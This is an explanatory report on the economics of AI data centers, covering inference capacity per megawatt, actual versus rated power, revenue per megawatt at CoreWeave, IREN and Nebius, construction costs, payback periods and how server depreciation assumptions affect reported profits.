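The two sides are equal at about 870 users. Above that number, arithmetic limits the rack. Below it, memory is the limit and some of the arithmetic capacity sits idle, so a chip with more arithmetic capacity and the same memory speed would not serve users any faster.

This calculation is idealized. When Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and the estimate for one rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

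The length of the requests matters even more. Epoch AI estimated how much the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had served this model:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion |

Every row has the same chips and power supply, yet output falls 40-fold. A figure for tokens per megawatt therefore means little without the request length.

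AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, tend to make long requests. A coding agent may send its whole history back to the model each time it runs a test or opens a file. The server can avoid reprocessing that history by keeping the cached notes, which saves arithmetic but fills memory. SemiAnalysis describes long conversations overflowing the chips' fast memory, which forces operators to move some of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

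For this reason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming each has 262,000 cached tokens of history and about 1,000 new tokens.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If 8-bit arithmetic capacity per megawatt rose 1.4-fold over that year, agent capacity per megawatt rose about 2.5-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6 × 1.4).

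Growth that fast probably won't last. According to iXBT's article, a GB300, the later Blackwell model, has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, from the previous generation. Vera Rubin, the next generation, should have only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU. The index also measures potential performance, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If older chips come closer to their predictions, the true growth was less than 4.6-fold.

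Gains per GPU are also larger than gains per megawatt, because newer GPUs use more power. A GB300 is rated at about 1.4 kW, twice as much as an H200, so an eightfold gain per GPU is about a fourfold gain per watt of chip power.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures performance per megawatt directly. Its benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while responding to each quickly enough. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s do on this test. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of about 24.

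One comparison of the same two chips gives a fourfold gain and another gives more than twentyfold. The speed requirement probably explains part of the difference. An older system may meet a strict speed target only by serving very few agents at once, which wastes most of its capacity. Nvidia also chose which result to publicize, and "up to" means that other settings gave smaller gains. An operator whose customers accept slower answers can expect a gain nearer the lower figure.

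### Rated power and actual draw

A server's power rating is a maximum that it rarely reaches. An eight-GPU H100 server typically uses about 7.3 kW while training a model, which is 72% of the 10.2 kW maximum for Nvidia's own version. Training usually takes 70 to 80% of rated power because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

The agent benchmark shows a similar gap between measured and rated power for inference. Wccftech's article also lists 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. Dividing these by the agents per megawatt gives a measured power of about 0.94 kW per GB300 and 0.54 kW per H200, or 67% and 77% of the chips' rated power.

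With 100 MW for servers, an operator that plans on 7.3 kW per server can fit about 13,700 of them, compared with about 9,800 at 10.2 kW. The extra 40% is about as large as the gain from a year of progress in chips, and it needs no new grid connection. A developer can instead request less power for the same number of chips, which saves money where the utility charges for reserved megawatts whether or not the site uses them.

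The modeled site can run on 131 MW because its servers draw less than their maximum. At maximum draw, the 12,500 servers would use 127.5 MW, leaving only 3.5 MW for cooling. At their actual draw of 7.3 kW each, they use 91 MW, which leaves 40 MW for cooling, networking and short peaks.

Installing more servers than a site can run at full power is risky because they may all peak together. The GPUs in a training job work in step, so the servers can approach their combined rated power for a few seconds even if their average is much lower. With 40% extra servers, those seconds can overload a transformer or trip a breaker. Operators usually prevent this with software that caps each server's power, which slows the job slightly whenever the cap takes effect. A site that runs many unrelated requests has less of this problem because their peaks rarely coincide exactly, though daytime demand raises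 all of them.

Epoch AI starts from rated power when it converts a site's power to a number of chips, so a site that plans on actual draw could hold more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

### Replacing the chips on a fixed power supply

When a site can't get more power, its owner can still add computing by replacing the chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, the site can do 1.4ⁿ times as much computing after *n* years, or 3.8 times as much after four.

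If the 300 MW campus from earlier opens with GB200 chips, at about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it starts with around 355,000. Four years later, new chips on the same power supply would bring it to nearly 1.4 million. That is about twice what New Carlisle had in March 2026, when New Carlisle had three times the campus's power. If computing per megawatt instead grew 30% a year, the rate implied by the step from the H100 to the GB200, the campus would reach about 1 million, or 2.9 times its starting capacity.

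These figures assume that the owner replaces all the servers at once. If the owner replaces a quarter of them every year, the site has a mix of new chips and chips up to three years old, and about 65% of the computing of an all-new site. Its computing still grows 1.4-fold a year, but from a lower level. Either way, replacement alone increases computing much more slowly than the world's AI arithmetic capacity grew in the latest year, which was 2.6-fold.

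Replacing older racks with newer ones barely changes a data center's total heat output, because the power supply stays the same. The chillers and cooling towers outside can often stay. Cooling the hall itself is harder because newer racks concentrate the heat. Four eight-GPU H100 servers in a rack use at most about 41 kW, while a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs uses about 132 kW. The same power supply therefore feeds fewer than a third as many racks, and each needs more than three times as much electricity and cooling.

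Air can't remove that much heat from one rack, so an older hall needs liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates that absorb the servers' heat, then passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). An owner replacing air-cooled H100s has to install coolant pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and run heavier power cables to each rack. Halls designed for liquid cooling will be easier to refit, unless the next racks need larger pipes and cables too.

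The owner also earns no money from the hall during the work. Nebius needs a few months to bring a new hall into service, and a refit that includes new pipes could take as long. Leaving the hall idle for three months would lose about 6% of the computing the old chips would have done over four years, which is small next to a threefold gain. The owner has to obtain and pay for the new chips, and whether the swap is profitable depends on what the old servers could still earn.

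## How do analysts turn megawatts into revenue?

Analysts usually forecast a cloud company's revenue from its active power. They estimate how many megawatts it had running on average during a quarter, multiply by what a megawatt earns in a year, and divide by four:

$$\text{quarterly revenue} = \text{average active MW} \times \frac{\text{yearly revenue per MW}}{4}$$

A company that runs 100 MW all quarter and earns $12 million a year per megawatt would report $300 million in quarterly revenue. Because new capacity opens during the quarter, analysts normally average the active power at its start and end. To forecast later quarters, they add each new site's megawatts in the quarter when they expect it to open. Most mistakes come from dividing revenue by the wrong megawatts.

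### What a megawatt of chips rents for

For a company that rents out chips, revenue per megawatt depends on how many chips a megawatt can run, what they rent for, and how many hours customers pay for:

$$\text{yearly revenue per MW} = \text{GPUs per MW} \times \text{hourly rent} \times 8{,}760 \times \text{share of hours paid for}$$

A GB200 GPU needs about 2.1 kW of IT power, so a megawatt runs about 476 of them. Rented at $3 an hour each for all 8,760 hours of the year, they bring in $12.5 million, or $10 million if customers pay for only 80% of the hours. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses the same rent for a cluster of GB300s and gets about $12 million.

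An older chip can earn as much per megawatt as a newer one because it uses less power. An H100 needs only 1.39 kW, so a megawatt runs about 720 of them, and at the 2025 rent of $2.40 an hour they would bring in about $15 million a year. That suggests $3 an hour is a low rent for a GB200, which does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call their $3 figure conservative.

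The most quoted range comes from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he put the price of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year and said the price was starting to rise. In an interview earlier that year, he had used roughly $10 million.

Prices in new contracts are well above that range:

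- Nebius signed deals of one to three years in the second quarter at $20 to 25 million per megawatt, according to the earnings call that MBI Deep Dives quotes. In the third quarter the figure passed $25 million, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026).
- IREN, a bitcoin miner that is converting its sites to AI, signed a five-year contract at about $22 million, and the customer will prepay 90% of the cost of the GPUs, according to *Bitcoin-Mining-Umsatz bricht um 58 Prozent ein* (2026).
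- SpaceX charges $30 to 50 million for large clusters that it can deliver in three to five months, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Its customers can cancel at 90 days' notice.

Patel's range probably describes the price of most running capacity, which is often under contracts a year or more old. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 million per megawatt under such a contract. To forecast a cloud company's revenue for next year, an analyst needs both the old price for megawatts already under contract and the new price for those still unsold.

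### Four businesses on the same megawatt

Several companies can earn money from one megawatt, and the amounts differ enormously.

| Business | What it supplies | Yearly revenue per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power, cooling | $1.2–2.3 million |
| Renter of bare chips | The above, plus servers | $10–15 million; over $20 million in new contracts |
| Full cloud service | The above, plus software and support | $7–13 million for most neoclouds; up to $30 million in an optimistic case |
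| AI lab | Answers from its own models | Up to $50 million on the capacity that serves customers |

The landlord range comes from the analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Neoclouds*, as does the $7 to 13 million for both bare-chip renters and full cloud services. Landlords earn the least, but their tenants bear the risk that the chips become obsolete. Core Scientific, which has 12-year contracts as a landlord to CoreWeave, earns about $1.4 million per megawatt, according to Bajarin (2026), in *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models*.

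A full cloud service should earn more than bare chips, because the customer also gets software that manages the servers. The $30 million in the table is what the developer Crusoe thinks it could earn by running AI models for customers. CoreWeave's actual average is about $9 million, which shows little premium for software. One likely reason is that it sells mostly to a few very large buyers, who can negotiate lower prices. Microsoft alone accounted for 67% of its revenue in 2025.

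Patel's figure of $50 million per megawatt for AI labs is the most Anthropic has earned, and it covers only the capacity that answers customers' requests. The labs also use a lot of capacity for training and research, which bring in no direct revenue. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million in its first profitable quarter. Patel says that this was the second quarter of 2026 and that Anthropic's capacity was growing from under 2 GW in January to over 5 GW in December. If it grew steadily, it averaged about 3 GW in that quarter, so annualized revenue was about $14 million per megawatt across the whole company. That is close to what Patel says a megawatt costs to rent, which fits an operating margin of 5%.

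Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues go higher still, estimating that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 million per megawatt by selling tokens from GB300s. They simulated how fast the chips could serve recorded coding sessions and applied the rates the labs charge software developers. The estimate assumes a fully booked cluster. A lab that serves many subscribers at a flat monthly price, or has older chips, will earn less. SemiAnalysis published this estimate and its founder gave the $50 million estimate, so the two are not independent.

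Adding up the rows of the table would count the same money several times, because the lab pays the cloud company out of its revenue, and the cloud company in turn pays the landlord.

### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave publishes its active power every quarter, so anyone can test the model on it. Its revenue for July to September was $3,661 million, or $14.6 billion at a yearly rate. Active power was 1.5 GW at the end of June, according to The Energy Mag (2026), and over 1.7 GW at the end of September, so the average was about 1.6 GW:

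$$\frac{\$3{,}661\text{ million} \times 4}{1{,}600\text{ MW}} \approx \$9.2\text{ million per MW}$$

Jim Chanos, a short seller who profits if CoreWeave's shares fall, published the same figure and noted that it was lower than a year earlier, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave (2025) reported revenue of $1,365 million and active power that grew by about 120 MW to 590 MW. Average power was therefore 530 MW and annualized revenue per megawatt was $10.3 million, so the 2026 figure was about 11% lower.

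Averaging capacity at the start and end of a quarter gives only a rough estimate of revenue per megawatt when a lot of capacity opens at once. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW and had revenue of $2.58 billion. Using its average capacity of 1.25 GW, that is an annualized $8.3 million per megawatt. If all the new halls had opened on the last day of June, the company would have earned that revenue on 1 GW, or $10.3 million per megawatt. Opening dates alone can therefore account for part of any change in revenue per megawatt between quarters.

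CoreWeave expects active power to pass 1.85 GW by the end of December. If annual revenue per megawatt stayed at $9.2 million, an average of 1.775 GW would bring in about $4.1 billion in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave expects more, because it forecasts annualized revenue of $20 to 21 billion in December, or about $11 million per megawatt on 1.85 GW.

Higher prices explain some of the increase. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Rents for its older chips rose 30% to 50% from the previous quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). These increases probably apply only to new and renewed contracts, so the average price rises slowly. Capacity that opened during the third quarter will also earn revenue for all of the fourth.

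Revenue per megawatt also helps show the scale of CoreWeave's losses. At a yearly rate, each active megawatt earned $9.2 million and cost $8.6 million to operate, including server depreciation. That left about $0.5 million, which was less than the $2.1 million of interest on the company's debt. More megawatts at the same price would increase both the revenue and the loss.

### Dividing by the wrong megawatts

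The same quarter gives very different results if someone divides by another count of megawatts:

| Megawatts used | Size (MW) | Yearly revenue per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted, end of September | 4,600 | $3.2 million |
| Active, end of September | 1,700 | $8.6 million |
| Active, average for the quarter | 1,600 | $9.2 million |
| Active, end of June | 1,500 | $9.8 million |
| Average active, converted to facility power at a PUE of 1.4 | 2,240 | $6.5 million |

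The last row treats CoreWeave's active power as IT power. If it is facility power instead, converting it to IT power gives revenue of about $12.8 million per megawatt of IT power. Landlords, developers and analysts don't all use the same measure, so a difference of 20% to 40% between two published figures may come only from the measures used.

IREN's figures show how much revenue per megawatt can depend on how power is measured. In May, IREN (2026) aimed for $3.7 billion of yearly revenue from 480 MW, or $7.7 million per megawatt. In August, IREN (2026) had contracts worth $4 billion a year for its 2026 capacity, which it described as 0.3 GW of IT power, or $13.3 million per megawatt. The August total was only 8% above the May target, so most of the increase per megawatt came from the change in the measure of power. IREN's contract with Nvidia falls in between, at $3.4 billion over five years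 for 60 MW, or $11.3 million per megawatt a year.

IREN's figure is compatible with CoreWeave's $9.2 million because IREN signed most of its contracts recently, at 2026 prices, and its figure is a target for sites, most of which had not opened. CoreWeave's is an average over contracts it signed across several years.

Bajarin gives two figures for CoreWeave, $18.5 million per megawatt of active power and $5.3 million per megawatt of contracted power. The first is twice the figure above. CoreWeave had about 1 GW active in the spring of 2026, so the first figure implies yearly revenue of about $18.5 billion, more than the company earned even two quarters later. The calculation probably counts revenue from contracts for halls that had not opened but only the megawatts already active, which would make any fast-growing company look very profitable.

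The opposite mistake is to divide current revenue by all contracted capacity, including sites that haven't been built, which makes revenue per megawatt look too low. Bajarin's figure for Nebius as a whole is about $0.5 million per megawatt, against an estimated $16 million for its contract with Microsoft. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that Nebius had revenue of about $980 million in the first half of 2026, or $2 billion a year, and 4 GW contracted at the end of September. Dividing $2 billion by 4 GW gives $0.5 million per megawatt, but most of those megawatts do not exist yet.

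### Run rates

Companies often publish an annualized run rate as well as their revenue. CoreWeave calculates it by multiplying revenue from the last month of the quarter by 12. When capacity is growing, the run rate is a better guide to next quarter's revenue than the reported quarterly figure, because it more fully reflects data halls that opened late in the quarter.

IREN's run rate matches the model's prediction. Its AI cloud business had revenue of $200 million in the September quarter and ended the quarter with a run rate of $1 billion (Kollmann, 2026, *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*). IREN expects December-quarter revenue of about a quarter of that run rate, because most new capacity will open only at the end of December or later (*IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch*, 2026).

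Nebius's run rate probably multiplies one-time revenue by 12. Nebius (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $980.8 million, and Zacks gives a run rate of $6.4 billion. If Nebius uses the same definition as CoreWeave, September alone brought in about $530 million, more than half the quarter's revenue. But about $325 million of the quarter's revenue was nonrecurring. Nebius books this revenue when it switches on its platform on servers that a partner has paid for. The remaining cloud revenue was about $650 million, or $216 million a month. Adding the $325 million to one such month gives $541 million, close to September's implied total.

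Nebius's own forecast also suggests an annual run rate below $6.4 billion. The company expects about $3.0 billion in revenue for 2026 and had earned $1.96 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $1.04 billion for the fourth quarter. A $6.4 billion run rate would bring in $1.6 billion a quarter. The recurring run rate in September was probably closer to $2.6 billion.

### What a megawatt costs to build

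Published costs for an AI data center range from about $30 million to $60 million per megawatt. The low end is Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate per megawatt of facility power, which corresponds to $44 million per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI calculates the hardware cost by multiplying the number of GB200 servers a site's IT power could run by the price of each.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of $35 million per megawatt by the brokerage Bernstein. Bernstein priced a GB200 rack at $3.4 million and the building and equipment around it at $2.5 million. At $5.9 million per rack, the $35 billion for a gigawatt buys about 5,900 racks, or one for every 169 kW. A rack uses about 132 kW, so Bernstein's gigawatt probably includes power for cooling, which makes its estimate comparable with Epoch AI's $30 million. Nvidia's own estimate was $50 to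 60 million per megawatt, which Bernstein thought already included future, more expensive chips.

The highest estimate, about $59 million per megawatt, comes from Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, which developed the Stargate campus in Abilene. Wang (2026) quotes it in *Economics of a Megawatt of AI Data Center*, almost certainly from a lecture Lochmiller gave in a Stanford seminar in spring 2026. Stanford University's *Economics of the AI Supercycle* lists him as a guest speaker, and two summaries of the lecture, Summify's *Stanford MS&E435 Economics of the AI Supercycle* and Fighter's World's *From Electrons to Tokens*, give $60 million with the same components.

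| Component | Cost per MW |
|---|---|
| GPUs | $30 million |
| Networking, processors, storage and other IT equipment | About $10 million |
| Construction labor | $4.7 million |
| Materials | $3.9 million |
| Natural gas turbine | $3.0 million |
| Fitting out the halls | $2.6 million |
| Electrical and mechanical equipment | $3.5 million |
| Design, legal and other soft costs | $1.5 million |

The last six rows add up to $19.2 million. Adding the $40 million of IT equipment brings the total to $59.2 million, which is why some people quote $59 million and others $60 million.

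Lochmiller's figure is $16 million higher than Epoch AI's figure for IT power. About $10 million of the gap is hardware. If Lochmiller's $30 million of GPUs bought GB200s, each would cost about $63,000. Bernstein's rack price works out to $47,000 per GPU, even including the rack's other computing hardware, so Crusoe is probably pricing newer chips. The other $6 million is for the building and its power supply. Crusoe's figure includes its own gas plant, and the price of turbines has risen from $1 million to $3 million per megawatt. For a grid-connected site with last year's chips, a figure closer to $44 million is a better estimate.

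CoreWeave's spending is roughly consistent with Lochmiller's figure of $40 million per megawatt for IT equipment. The company expects capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and should add about 1 GW of active power during the year, which works out to about $38 million per added megawatt. That is mainly the cost of servers, because CoreWeave leases most of its buildings. The match is partly a coincidence, since some of the money pays for servers that will start operating in 2027.

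### How long until the money comes back

Simple payback is the capital cost divided by what a megawatt earns in a year after running costs:

$$\text{payback in years} = \frac{\text{capital cost per MW}}{\text{yearly revenue per MW} - \text{yearly running cost per MW}}$$

Lochmiller put running costs at $1 to 2 million and payback at four years for renting out chips and two years for running models as a service. Including the running costs would add a few months to each payback period.

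| Case | Capital cost | Yearly revenue | Yearly running cost | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, renting chips | $60 million | $15 million | $1.5 million | 4.4 years |
| Crusoe, running models as a service | $60 million | $30 million | $1.5 million | 2.1 years |
| New contract at Nebius's latest price, whole site | $60 million | $25 million | $1.5 million | 2.6 years |
| CoreWeave's average, servers only | $38 million | $9.2 million | $3.5 million | 6.7 years |

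CoreWeave's running cost is higher because it includes rent for its buildings. Its payback is somewhat shorter than in the table, since many of its servers cost less than this year's. At Epoch AI's $30 million for hardware, its payback would be about 5.3 years, which is still a long time for equipment that loses value every year.

The companies themselves report much shorter payback periods. IREN reported about two years on contracts of over $20 million per megawatt a year, and Nebius reported 19 months on contracts of over $25 million. Multiplying each price by its payback period gives about $40 million per megawatt in both cases, which covers only the IT equipment. ServerNews describes Nebius's figure as based on revenue, so it also leaves out running costs. Including the cost of the building and the running costs lengthens Nebius's payback period from 19 months to about 31.

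Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put SpaceX's capital at $50 million per megawatt and its revenue at $30 to 50 million per megawatt a year. At those figures, SpaceX would recover its capital in 12 to 20 months, ignoring running costs, rather than in less than a year as they argue. Its customers can leave at 90 days' notice, so even this payback time depends on prices staying high.

### Tracking sites before companies report

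CoreWeave publishes its active power, but most companies don't, so investors buy estimates from firms that track data centers. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* is a spreadsheet that covers more than 5,000 data centers and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. SemiAnalysis updates it every quarter and sells it to cloud companies, equipment makers and investors.

SemiAnalysis uses different evidence at each stage of a site's development. Property records and permits show that someone is assembling land. Software that compares satellite images detects grading and foundations. Once the roof is on, SemiAnalysis estimates the planned capacity from the cooling plant and generators, much as Epoch AI does. Utility filings and public-records requests show when the power supply is switched on. Finally, SemiAnalysis checks whether chips have arrived.

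For that check, SemiAnalysis estimates how many chips each company is buying and multiplies by the power each chip needs, including its share of other equipment. It then compares the result with the power capacity of the data halls the company will have ready. Suppose a neocloud is due to receive 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which need about 210 MW of IT power, but its sites will have only 150 MW. About 29,000 GPUs would wait in storage, and a forecast that counted them would overstate revenue by 40%. If the halls have more power than the chips can use, chip deliveries limit revenue instead. SemiAnalysis also divides the megawatts among the companies that use them, which matters because OpenAI's capacity may sit in a building that Oracle or CoreWeave reports as its own.

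Every quarter SemiAnalysis compares the megawatts each company promised with those it delivered. An analyst can use that record to forecast later opening dates for a company that is usually late. Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate SemiAnalysis's model is, because the site data are private and the product page gives no margin of error. Epoch AI tracks far fewer sites but publishes both its site data and its margin of error.

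Analysts can use site records to make a rough revenue forecast before a company reports earnings. By Epoch AI's count, CoreWeave's campus in Denton gained 195 MW between December 2025 and July 2026. At the company's average of $9.2 million in yearly revenue per megawatt, that should add about $1.8 billion a year.

### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose the 300 MW example campus opens one 100 MW building at the start of April, one in July and one in October, and each megawatt earns $12 million a year. Here is the first year's revenue if the campus is on time and if every building is six months late:

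| Quarter | On time: active MW | On time: revenue | Late: active MW | Late: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| April–June | 100 | $300 million | 0 | $0 |
| July–September | 200 | $600 million | 0 | $0 |
| October–December | 300 | $900 million | 100 | $300 million |
| Year | | $1,800 million | | $300 million |

A six-month delay removes five sixths of the first year's revenue, because most of the megawatts were due late in the year. It removes another $300 million in the second year, because the third building opens in April instead of at the start of the year. From then on, the campus earns what it would have earned on time.

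The owner may also be paying for servers it can't use. At $40 million per megawatt, the servers for 300 MW cost $12 billion. IREN pays between 6% and 9% interest on its recent GPU loans, and at those rates a six-month delay would cost $360 million to $540 million in interest. An owner that learns of the delay early enough can postpone delivery and avoid much of this cost.

The effect of a delay on annual revenue also depends on when in the year it happens. IREN had planned to reach a run rate of over $4 billion by the end of December 2026 and now expects it in January or February, because Microsoft asked for a design change and some suppliers were late. Going from a run rate of $1 billion to $4 billion adds $250 million of revenue a month, but nearly all of the lost revenue falls in 2027. Nebius's 2026 revenue fell further short, because leased data halls it had expected in 2026 will open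 in the first half of 2027. It now forecasts revenue at the low end of its range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion and has moved its target of a $7 billion run rate from December to February, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End* (2026).

Customers usually keep their contracts when capacity is delayed. Nebius says its customers' contracts remain in place. Fortune (2025) reported that when a landlord's delay cut CoreWeave's 2025 forecast, the customer extended the contract's end date to keep its total value the same. The revenue then arrives later and comes from chips that are six months older.

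## How does depreciation change the value of a powered megawatt?

A data center's building and grid connection can last for decades, but the servers inside lose much of their value within a few years. Companies record that loss as depreciation, a yearly expense that spreads a machine's price over its useful life, which is the company's own estimate of how long it will use the machine. A shorter estimate raises the yearly expense and makes each megawatt look less profitable. If the chips actually lose their earning power sooner, the megawatt is also worth less, because its owner has to buy new servers more often.

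### The yearly charge

Microsoft, like most large companies, uses the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

$$\text{yearly depreciation} = \frac{\text{purchase price} - \text{expected resale value}}{\text{useful life in years}}$$

Suppose the servers for a megawatt cost $30 million, as Epoch AI estimates, and have no resale value. The table shows how their useful life changes the yearly depreciation charge and the book value, which is the price minus depreciation so far. The last column is CoreWeave's average revenue of $9.2 million per megawatt, minus depreciation and $3.5 million of running costs, including building rent.

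| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Book value after three years | Yearly profit before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $5 million | $15 million | $0.7 million |
| Four years | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | –$1.8 million |
| Three years | $10 million | $0 | –$4.3 million |

The company pays the same $30 million in every row. A longer life only moves the expense into later years.

The assumed life of the servers matters most when a company is growing. A company that buys one megawatt of servers every year eventually records $30 million of depreciation a year with either a six-year life (six batches at $5 million each) or a three-year life (three batches at $10 million each). But if it buys one megawatt in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, its third-year depreciation is $35 million with a six-year life and $70 million with a three-year life.

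Buildings add far less to the yearly depreciation charge than servers do. At the end of 2025, Amazon used useful lives of up to 40 years for buildings, 10 to 13 for heavy equipment and five to six for servers, according to a table on edgar.tools. Epoch AI estimates that the building and its power and cooling equipment cost $14 million per megawatt. Spread over 25 years, that is less than $0.6 million a year, so servers account for about 90% of a data center's yearly depreciation. The large share of short-lived servers can also make comparisons with earlier building booms misleading, because companies depreciated steel mills and railroad tracks over 40 to 45 years, Fortune (2026) reported.

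In July 2026 Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. It expected little effect on that year's profit but a larger one on reported capital spending, because accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so fewer of Microsoft's future leases will count as capital spending. The company lowered its capital spending forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion although its plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI*. Twenty-five years may be too long for a building full of AI servers. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* cites a 2024 Uptime Institute study that put the average life of a data center at 11.3 years.

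### Server lives in company accounts

The largest cloud companies lengthened their server lives in the early 2020s. Amazon has since partly reversed that change.

| Company | Server life in recent accounts | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Some servers from six years to five, January 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Six years | From four years, 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | From four to five years, January 2025 |
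| Microsoft | Two to six years | From four years to six, July 2022 |

The Alphabet figures come from theCUBE Research and run to 2025. Microsoft's range comes from its annual report for the year to June 2026, which does not specify the useful life it assumes for GPUs. Microsoft said on an earlier earnings call that it gets six years from the servers and GPUs in its data centers, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*.

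Amazon's changes show how much the estimated useful life of servers affects depreciation. It raised the estimate from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024, and the second change cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion. It then returned some servers to five years, which added $1.4 billion in 2025. Amazon attributed this to the faster pace of technology, especially in AI, according to the filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

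Meta lengthened its estimate of how long its servers will last in the same month that Amazon shortened its own. Hudson Labs estimates that Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit, about 4% of the year's earnings. Both estimates of server life can be reasonable, because Amazon rents its servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta uses its chips itself and can keep old ones on work such as ranking ads.

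Neoclouds differ even more. Introl's *GPU Depreciation Strategies* reports that CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, while Nebius was using four years in 2025. On identical servers costing $30 million per megawatt, CoreWeave would record $5 million of depreciation a year and Nebius $7.5 million. Comparing their profits requires adjusting for that $2.5 million difference, which is more than a quarter of what CoreWeave earns from a megawatt.

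### Michael Burry's charge

Investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that the big technology companies depreciate chips over five to six years, although the chips stay competitive for only two or three. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’*, he calculated that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. He called the practice a common fraud, although the companies publish the useful lives they assume.

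If Burry is right about the chips, his total is now too low. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. About two thirds of Microsoft's spending in the spring quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors and GPUs. If that share holds for all four companies, they will buy roughly $490 billion of this equipment this year. Its depreciation would be about $82 billion a year over six years, or $163 billion a year over three, so by the end of 2028 the 2026 purchases alone would account for nearly all of Burry's $176 billion.

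Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they see them stay in use, according to National Law Review. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said customers had already contracted for many of its new GPUs for most of their useful life. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said software updates let the company run even the latest models on older machines. Older GPUs can also move from training to less demanding work, such as serving smaller models. SiliconANGLE (2025) argues that this keeps them useful for a long time, though perhaps not for as long as ordinary processors were before generative AI.

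Hood's answer is strongest for Microsoft's own accounts, because a signed contract fixes the revenue whatever happens to rents. The contract transfers the risk to the customer, who may still be paying for an old chip when better ones are cheaper. Neoclouds have less of this protection. Bajarin thinks that AI servers have an economic life of only three to four years, and finds that CoreWeave's customer contracts are shorter than its building leases. At the end of a four-year contract, servers on a six-year schedule still have a book value of $10 million per megawatt. To recover that over the remaining two years, the owner needs a customer who will pay at least $5 million a year above running costs for four-year-old chips.

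### Rents for older chips

Rents show what customers will pay for an old chip, so they are the best available test of Burry's claim. At 2025 rents, a megawatt of H100s earned about $15 million a year, far more than its running costs. Rents for the H100, now four years old, and for its predecessor, the A100, have since steadied or risen. CoreWeave's rents for older chips rose by 30% to 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Duprey (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that Carmen Li, the head of the price-tracking company Silicon Data, also said rents for some older chips were rising.

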